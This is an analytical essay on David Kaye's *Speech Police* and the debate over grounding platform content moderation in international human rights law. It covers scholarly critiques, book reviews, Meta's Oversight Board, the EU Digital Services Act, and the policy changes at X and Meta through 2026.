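The most thorough criticism comes from douek, who shares Kaye's aims and accepts that human rights law may be the least bad standard. But douek is suspicious of how readily the companies agreed to it. Twitter's chief executive endorsed the idea within months of Kaye's 2018 report, and Facebook followed in 2019. One would expect more resistance if the law really threatened their freedom to run their platforms as they liked.

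douek's explanation is that the law leaves the difficult decisions open. A useful test is whether a platform's lawyer, after consulting human rights law, would feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway. Removing incitement to genocide doesn't meet this test, because everyone already agrees that Facebook should do it. On harder questions, the legal sources conflict. The scholar Brenda Dvoskin pointed out in 2019 that the EU's highest court allows upload filters in some cases and may require them, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids blocking speech before publication. A platform with users in both Austria and Argentina can find legal support for using filters or for rejecting them.

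Human rights law also fits badly with much of moderators' daily work. According to douek, Facebook took down 35.7 million items for adult nudity between April and June 2020. The law would protect most spam and nudity from a government ban, but a platform that had to carry all of it might become unusable. Companies are also poorly placed to judge public morals in countries their staff barely know. Courts usually consider one speaker at a time, whereas a platform that makes millions of decisions will certainly get some wrong and has to choose which mistakes it would rather make.

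If the law settles so little, a company can cite it, carry on as before, and gain what douek calls unearned legitimacy. Researchers who observed Facebook's rule-writers did not see them refer to any specific human rights norm, even though the company said it had based its standards on human rights. Barrie Sander, who is more hopeful about Kaye's approach in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), also warns that companies may use the vocabulary of human rights to make minor reforms look more significant. Kaye's platform case law carries a risk too, because companies would produce decisions far faster than courts do, and their readings of Article 19 could start to influence the law that was supposed to restrain them.

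Kaye had answered part of this in his 2019 essay, in a passage that douek quotes. He wrote that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from", including decisions of the European and Inter-American human rights courts, African regional courts and UN bodies. This refutes the claim that there is nothing to apply, but it does less to resolve conflicts between rulings, because drawing on more courts also brings in more disagreements.

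Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, takes almost the opposite approach. In *United Nations Free Speech Standards as the Global Benchmark* (2021), she distinguishes UN standards from regional ones and wants platforms to follow the UN's most speech-protective interpretations. She admits that UN material is inconsistent and that some of it favors more restriction. She advises defenders of free speech to promote the protective parts, both at the UN and with the companies.

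Strossen argues that the platforms' hate speech policies probably violate UN standards. Her reading would constrain Facebook, which in the last quarter of 2020 acted against about 437,000 hate speech posts a day on Facebook and Instagram. Human rights law can therefore constrain platforms, but only if someone first chooses the strict interpretation. A company is free to choose a looser one, so this comes close to conceding douek's point. Even Strossen and Kaye, who are on the same side, disagree about which courts count.

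Benesch (2020) offers a more modest defense in *But Facebook's Not a Country*. She says companies cannot use the law "right off the shelf", and that someone must first work out which parts suit them. For instance, a state may restrict speech to protect national security, but Facebook has no national security to protect. Another UN treaty, on racial discrimination, requires bans on ideas of racial superiority that seem to go well beyond the Covenant, and she wants interpreters to reconcile the two treaties.

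Benesch does not see it as a great defect that the law permits several answers. Except for war propaganda and incitement, the Covenant does not dictate which speech to restrict. It sets out how to make restrictions, and platforms can arrive at different rules just as countries pass different laws. This fits the Pelosi example, where the test ruled out an unexplained deletion but did not settle the result. In reply, douek points out that clear rules and proportionate penalties are ordinary legal principles, which a company could adopt without invoking human rights. That is true, but without human rights law Kaye would lose his best argument against governments that censor, which is that they have promised to respect Article 19. They have made no such promise about good administration in general.

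Stefania Di Stefano (2024) defends the approach on different grounds in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*. She argues that critics rely on a traditional picture in which only states make and obey international law. She says all human rights law became more definite through interpretation, and that the definition of torture, for example, now covers conduct it once did not. The same could happen with moderation, but Facebook has a financial interest in how it interprets its own duties, while a court that rules on torture normally has none. Di Stefano suspects that complaints about vagueness are partly about who gets to interpret the law. If so, an independent body like Kaye's social media council matters more than the choice of legal text.

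### Participation and African law

Dvoskin also objects that the approach favors experts over public participation. Kaye's list of sources lends the objection some support, because few users could join an argument about decisions from courts on three continents. Kaye told the Carnegie Council that people around the world use the language of human rights when they confront governments, but that is probably truer of activists than of someone whose Instagram post has been deleted. His calls for public comment and local consultation are a better answer, though only a partial one, because the company would still make the decisions.

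In *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation* (2024), the legal scholar Yohannes Ayalew questions which human rights law the companies use. Ayalew notes that the human rights policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, names the main UN documents and an international declaration on labor rights, but nothing from Africa. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects peoples as well as individuals, and gives individuals duties toward their communities. Ayalew wants moderators to consider those duties and to weigh a post's effect on a community alongside the speaker's freedom.

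It is fair to criticize Meta for the omission, but less fair to criticize Kaye, who put African courts on his list. African institutions have not rejected his general approach either. In a 2019 declaration, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said that platforms should build human rights into their procedures and that states may order them to remove posts only in certain circumstances.

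Communal duties are a harder matter. The African Charter also protects "moral and traditional values", and a government could easily use that phrase against a gay activist or a religious dissenter. Kaye's 2018 report cites the UN Human Rights Committee's warning that limits based on public morals should not come from a single tradition. That safeguard seems necessary, but it means Kaye's framework cannot give communal values as much weight as some communities might want.

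Ayalew's most practical complaint is about language. Platforms do not publish their rules in most African languages, and Meta has not said how many moderators it has in each country. People can't foresee what a platform forbids if they can't read its rules, so by Kaye's own standard those rules fail the first part of the test. Companies would have to pay translators and moderators to fix this, but it wouldn't require agreement about individual and communal rights.

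## Reviews of the book and the record of its proposals since 2019

Reviewers in 2019 mostly liked *Speech Police*. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and praised its examples from places such as Syria and Myanmar, where access to information can be a matter of life and death. The reviewer was most interested in Kaye's account of how platforms make a lot of money by serving people a stream of posts that are less and less verifiable, and concluded that YouTube and Facebook have no incentive to clean up. The reviewer also claimed that the EU and the UN were pressing companies to police speech under threat of heavy fines. This is wrong about the UN, which cannot fine companies and whose own monitor, Kaye, opposed such fines.

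Library Journal praised Kaye's account of European regulation and of how moderation became a political issue, and recommended the book to people who had already followed the history of online expression. Porchlight Books, a bookseller with an interest in selling the book, published a long, warm review. It highlights Kaye's answer to Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook does not want to be an "arbiter of truth". Kaye says that nobody asked it to be one, and that researchers want Facebook's data to find out how false information affects the public.

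The technology blog Boing Boing reviewed the book on publication day and called its proposals sensible and modest. It blamed "decades of antitrust malpractice" for the platforms' power, a stronger claim than Kaye makes. It also said that the platforms' desire for sales offices in every country, including those with terrible human rights records, distorts their moderation, a commercial pressure other reviewers did not mention. The review's last paragraph is nearly identical to the writer Cory Doctorow's endorsement on the distributor's page, so the two count as one opinion. The other endorsements there, from Rebecca MacKinnon, Noah Feldman, Timothy Garton Ash and Sarah Roberts, may be sincere but are advertising.

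The technology news site ZDNet also reviewed the book. In the extract reprinted in Democracy Digest's *Democratic governance 'essential' for Internet regulation*, the reviewer describes Kaye as seeking a balance between free speech and the need to curb disinformation and abuse. Specialists wrote less about the book itself. The closest thing to an expert review is the Dangerous Speech Project's *What Speech Police by David Kaye Can Teach Us*, which applies Kaye's ideas to YouTube's handling of Steven Crowder and concludes that Kaye was right. Reviews in academic journals seem scarce. Legal scholars such as douek and Strossen argued about Kaye's approach at length, but mostly in response to his UN reports and the companies' promises.

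Ordinary readers were harder on the book, though about three quarters of its 229 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars. They often complained that it is short, lacks depth and has little new for anyone who follows the subject, which suggests Library Journal recommended it to the wrong people. A 144-page primer can fairly leave out a lot, and several readers valued it as one. One reader complained that Kaye ignores pressure from advertisers, but that looks mistaken given what Kirkus quotes.

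The reader Michael Erickson raises a better objection: he wished for a roadmap showing what would induce companies and governments to adopt the proposals. The book is a primer, but that doesn't excuse the gap, because Kaye was asking rich companies to give up some of their discretion. Events since 2019 make the objection look stronger.

### The companies adopt the language of human rights

Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, made the first prominent promise in August 2018, two months after Kaye presented his report on content moderation to the UN. Critics were attacking Dorsey for leaving the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones on the platform after other companies had removed him. Dorsey tweeted that Twitter had probably put too much weight on one value, and that "We need to root these values in human rights law." The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization, noted that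 the Universal Declaration protects free expression and read the tweet as a sign that Twitter might allow more speech. Twitter banned Jones about a month later. Dorsey's statement was compatible with either keeping Jones or banning him, which is close to what douek complains of.

In September 2019, Facebook said it would look to international human rights standards when deciding whether to leave up a newsworthy post that broke its rules. This was a narrow commitment, since it applied to exceptions and did not change the rules themselves. In March 2021 the company went further, adopting a corporate human rights policy that committed it to respecting rights as set out in the UN Guiding Principles.

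Two months later, the summary of *The Arrival of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, a podcast by Patja, Douek and colleagues (2021), said that Kaye's vision had "become mainstream". Kaye was the guest, and douek, his most thorough critic, was one of the hosts. The summary fairly described how companies and experts were talking. But companies could withdraw their policies as easily as they had adopted them, and neither Twitter nor Facebook had given users a right to enforce these promises.

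### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gave one outside body, the Oversight Board, some power over its moderation decisions. The board is a group of lawyers, journalists, former politicians and other experts who review those decisions. It began taking cases in October 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust, so that the company cannot simply stop the members' salaries after a decision it dislikes.

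A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to review the decision, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members picks the cases that seem most likely to guide future decisions. A panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, then takes each full case and invites public comments. The panel checks Meta's decision against the company's own rules and the three-part test. The full board reviews the draft decision before publishing it with reasons.

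Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, and should apply it to identical posts in the same context where it can. The board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these publicly but may reject them.

One of the board's first decisions, in January 2021, shows what this arrangement can achieve. Instagram's software had deleted a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because some photographs showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity for health awareness. Once the board took the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended, much as Kaye had in 2018, that the company tell people when software has removed their posts and let them appeal to a person in certain cases.

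The board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board agreed with the decision to suspend him but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. Facebook then set a term of two years. The three-part test seems to have had some influence on the board's decision, though any decent disciplinary code would also have required the penalty to appear in published rules.

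The Oversight Board's published reasoning is the closest thing to the platform case law Kaye wanted. Its decisions discuss the arguments on both sides, and later ones cite earlier ones. But in 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and published only around 50 decisions, many of them short rulings on mistakes Meta had already admitted. Meta's own reviewers and software decide practically everything else, and Meta still publishes no comparable collection of their decisions. The board is also not the industry-wide social media council that Kaye preferred.

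### The Digital Services Act

The EU went further than anyone else in adopting the approach Kaye had recommended to governments. Its Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024, mostly regulates how platforms make decisions. Small companies are exempt from many of the duties, and the heaviest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules partly address Kaye's worry that only Facebook and Google could afford to comply with such laws.

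| What Kaye proposed | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Explain removals | The platform tells the user which rule or law it applied and whether software was involved. This also covers hidden posts and lost income. |
| Let users appeal | Users have at least six months to complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint. |
| Set up an outside body | Users can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Its decisions do not bind the platform. |
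| Open platforms to researchers | The largest platforms must give qualified researchers access to data. |
| Study effects in advance | The largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to rights, elections and public debate, and reduce them. |

The outside bodies closely resemble the proposed social media council. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with money from the Oversight Board's trust and hears disputes about several companies' platforms. Its weakness is that a platform can decline to follow a decision it disagrees with.

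The explanations are a poorer match for platform case law. Platforms have sent billions of them to the European Commission's public database, and most consist of standard phrases filled in by software. Researchers can use them to count how often a platform cites a rule, but not to learn how it applies that rule to a hard case.

The EU's Digital Services Act still leaves platform staff to judge which posts are illegal, an arrangement Kaye disliked in Germany's NetzDG. A platform can lose its legal protection if it learns of an illegal post and fails to act quickly. However, the act sets no 24-hour deadline and does not oblige platforms to monitor everything users post. Officials as well as judges can issue removal orders where national law allows it, although Kaye wanted the courts to decide. But the platform has to tell the user about the order, whereas police referral units often avoided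 giving users notice.

The duty to reduce risks is the most open to abuse, because lawful speech can count as a risk to "civic discourse". In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk was to interview Trump live on X, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner then responsible for the act, published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under it and warning about harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. The act did not require X to cancel or alter the interview, but an official with influence over large fines had written to X's owner about a political conversation. Kaye's objection to police referrals seems to apply here too.

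### X and Meta change course

Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022. Within weeks he dismissed about half the staff, including the human rights team, and dissolved the council of outside groups that had advised the company on safety. He restored Trump's account after polling users, and did the same for Jones in December 2023. The polls were a form of public participation, but very different from what Kaye had in mind. The voters were whoever happened to see Musk's question, and they gave no reasons that anyone could apply to the next case. Dorsey's promise to root the company's values in human rights law had depended on his successors' willingness to keep it.

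In 2023 the company, which Musk renamed X, also ended the free data access that many researchers had relied on. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. It found that X obstructed researchers, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and misled people with blue check marks that anyone could buy.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the decision to fine X "censoring Americans", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026). The EU answered that the act has "nothing to do with censorship". The EU has the better argument on this fine, because X could correct all three faults without deleting any posts. The Commission had a separate inquiry open into how X handles illegal content and disinformation, and a penalty there would be harder to defend on those grounds.

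On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, under which outside organizations rated posts and Facebook labeled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. Users would write "community notes" instead, and a note would appear once people who usually disagree had rated it helpful. Meta would also stop using software to search for minor violations and would instead wait for someone to report them. New rules on hateful conduct let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

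Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and called the recent American election a cultural tipping point. Meta also gave a reason similar to Kaye's own arguments: it was deleting millions of posts a day and thought one or two in every ten deletions might be mistakes. Community notes add information and leave the post alone, which is arguably milder than reducing the post's reach, so the three-part test might favor them if they work as well.

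Meta's new rules on hateful conduct are harder to reconcile with the book. According to Erickson's summary on Goodreads, it suggests that companies identify users who are particularly vulnerable because of their religion, race or sexual orientation, and protect their place on the platform. Yet a strict reader of Article 19 such as Strossen could defend much of what Meta now permits, so human rights law again allows both policies.

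The UN Guiding Principles are much clearer about how Meta should have made the change, which was to study and consult first. In April 2025 the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had not said publicly what human rights review it had carried out, if any. The board asked Meta to assess the effects and publish the findings, but it could not suspend the new rules. Five years after the board's creation, its charter still let it overrule Meta only on individual posts, while Zuckerberg could rewrite the rules for billions of users in a morning. On the same day that it criticized the changes, the board ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer, and let two posts about transgender people stay up.

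### Kaye on Europe and the United States, 2025 and 2026

The dispute over European law led the House Judiciary Committee, whose 2018 hearing Kaye had found unserious, to invite him to a hearing in September 2025 entitled "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". Another witness was the British politician Nigel Farage, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Judiciary Hearing on Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* (2025) described the hearing as "political theater" that did little to clarify what the European rules contain.

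Kaye (2025), in *Written Testimony of David Kaye*, put the book's question more bluntly when he asked what justified leaving so much power over speech to "a handful of billionaires" in California. He argued that the Digital Services Act gave users notice and appeals and made platforms disclose how their systems work, without creating new powers to take down posts. He also argued that Europeans had made the law democratically, citing thousands of public comments and more than 2,300 proposed amendments. He did not claim to agree with all of it, and asked the committee what it would have platforms do about posts that encourage children to kill themselves.

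Kaye's defense of Britain's Online Safety Act is less convincing. He said that parts of it concerned him, especially age checks, which affect everyone's access to information, but that British courts can review it for violations of fundamental rights. German courts could also review NetzDG, and he still objected to it. Like NetzDG, the British act makes companies judge what is illegal, with fines of up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. He may have thought the American attack on these laws was the greater danger in 2025, but his 2017 objection to NetzDG also applies to the British act.

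Most of the testimony was about the United States. Kaye said that if he were still Special Rapporteur, the situation there "would raise the most serious alarms". Among other things, he accused the Trump administration of silencing government scientists, suing news organizations to extract settlements, and screening the social media accounts of people who want to visit the country. He also said that the Federal Trade Commission had held up a merger of two advertising firms until they committed to run ads on X. The commission's order did not require anyone to advertise on X, but it helped X by barring the merged firm from steering clients' money away from publishers because of their politics.

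In November 2025, Kaye argued in *In the Counsel's Chair*, an interview series from the legal newspaper Daily Journal, that American critics of European technology law often argue in bad faith. They may, but one of their arguments still deserves an answer. The House Judiciary Committee's *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2026), which announced a second hearing for that February, said European laws threaten what Americans can say online in the United States. A company that finds it cheaper to keep one set of rules may apply a European restriction everywhere. Kaye's usual reply, that Brussels has no power to censor an American directly, doesn't quite address this.

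Just before Christmas 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Breton and several people who campaign against online hate, including the two leaders of HateAid, the German group whose reaction to the end of NetzDG had been mixed. Kaye (2026), in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, called the restrictions unprecedented. Breton had held public power over X and, in his letter to Musk, had misused it or come close. HateAid's leaders, who had no power to remove anything, had reported posts, supported victims and argued for stricter rules, and the American government kept them out of the country in the name of free speech.
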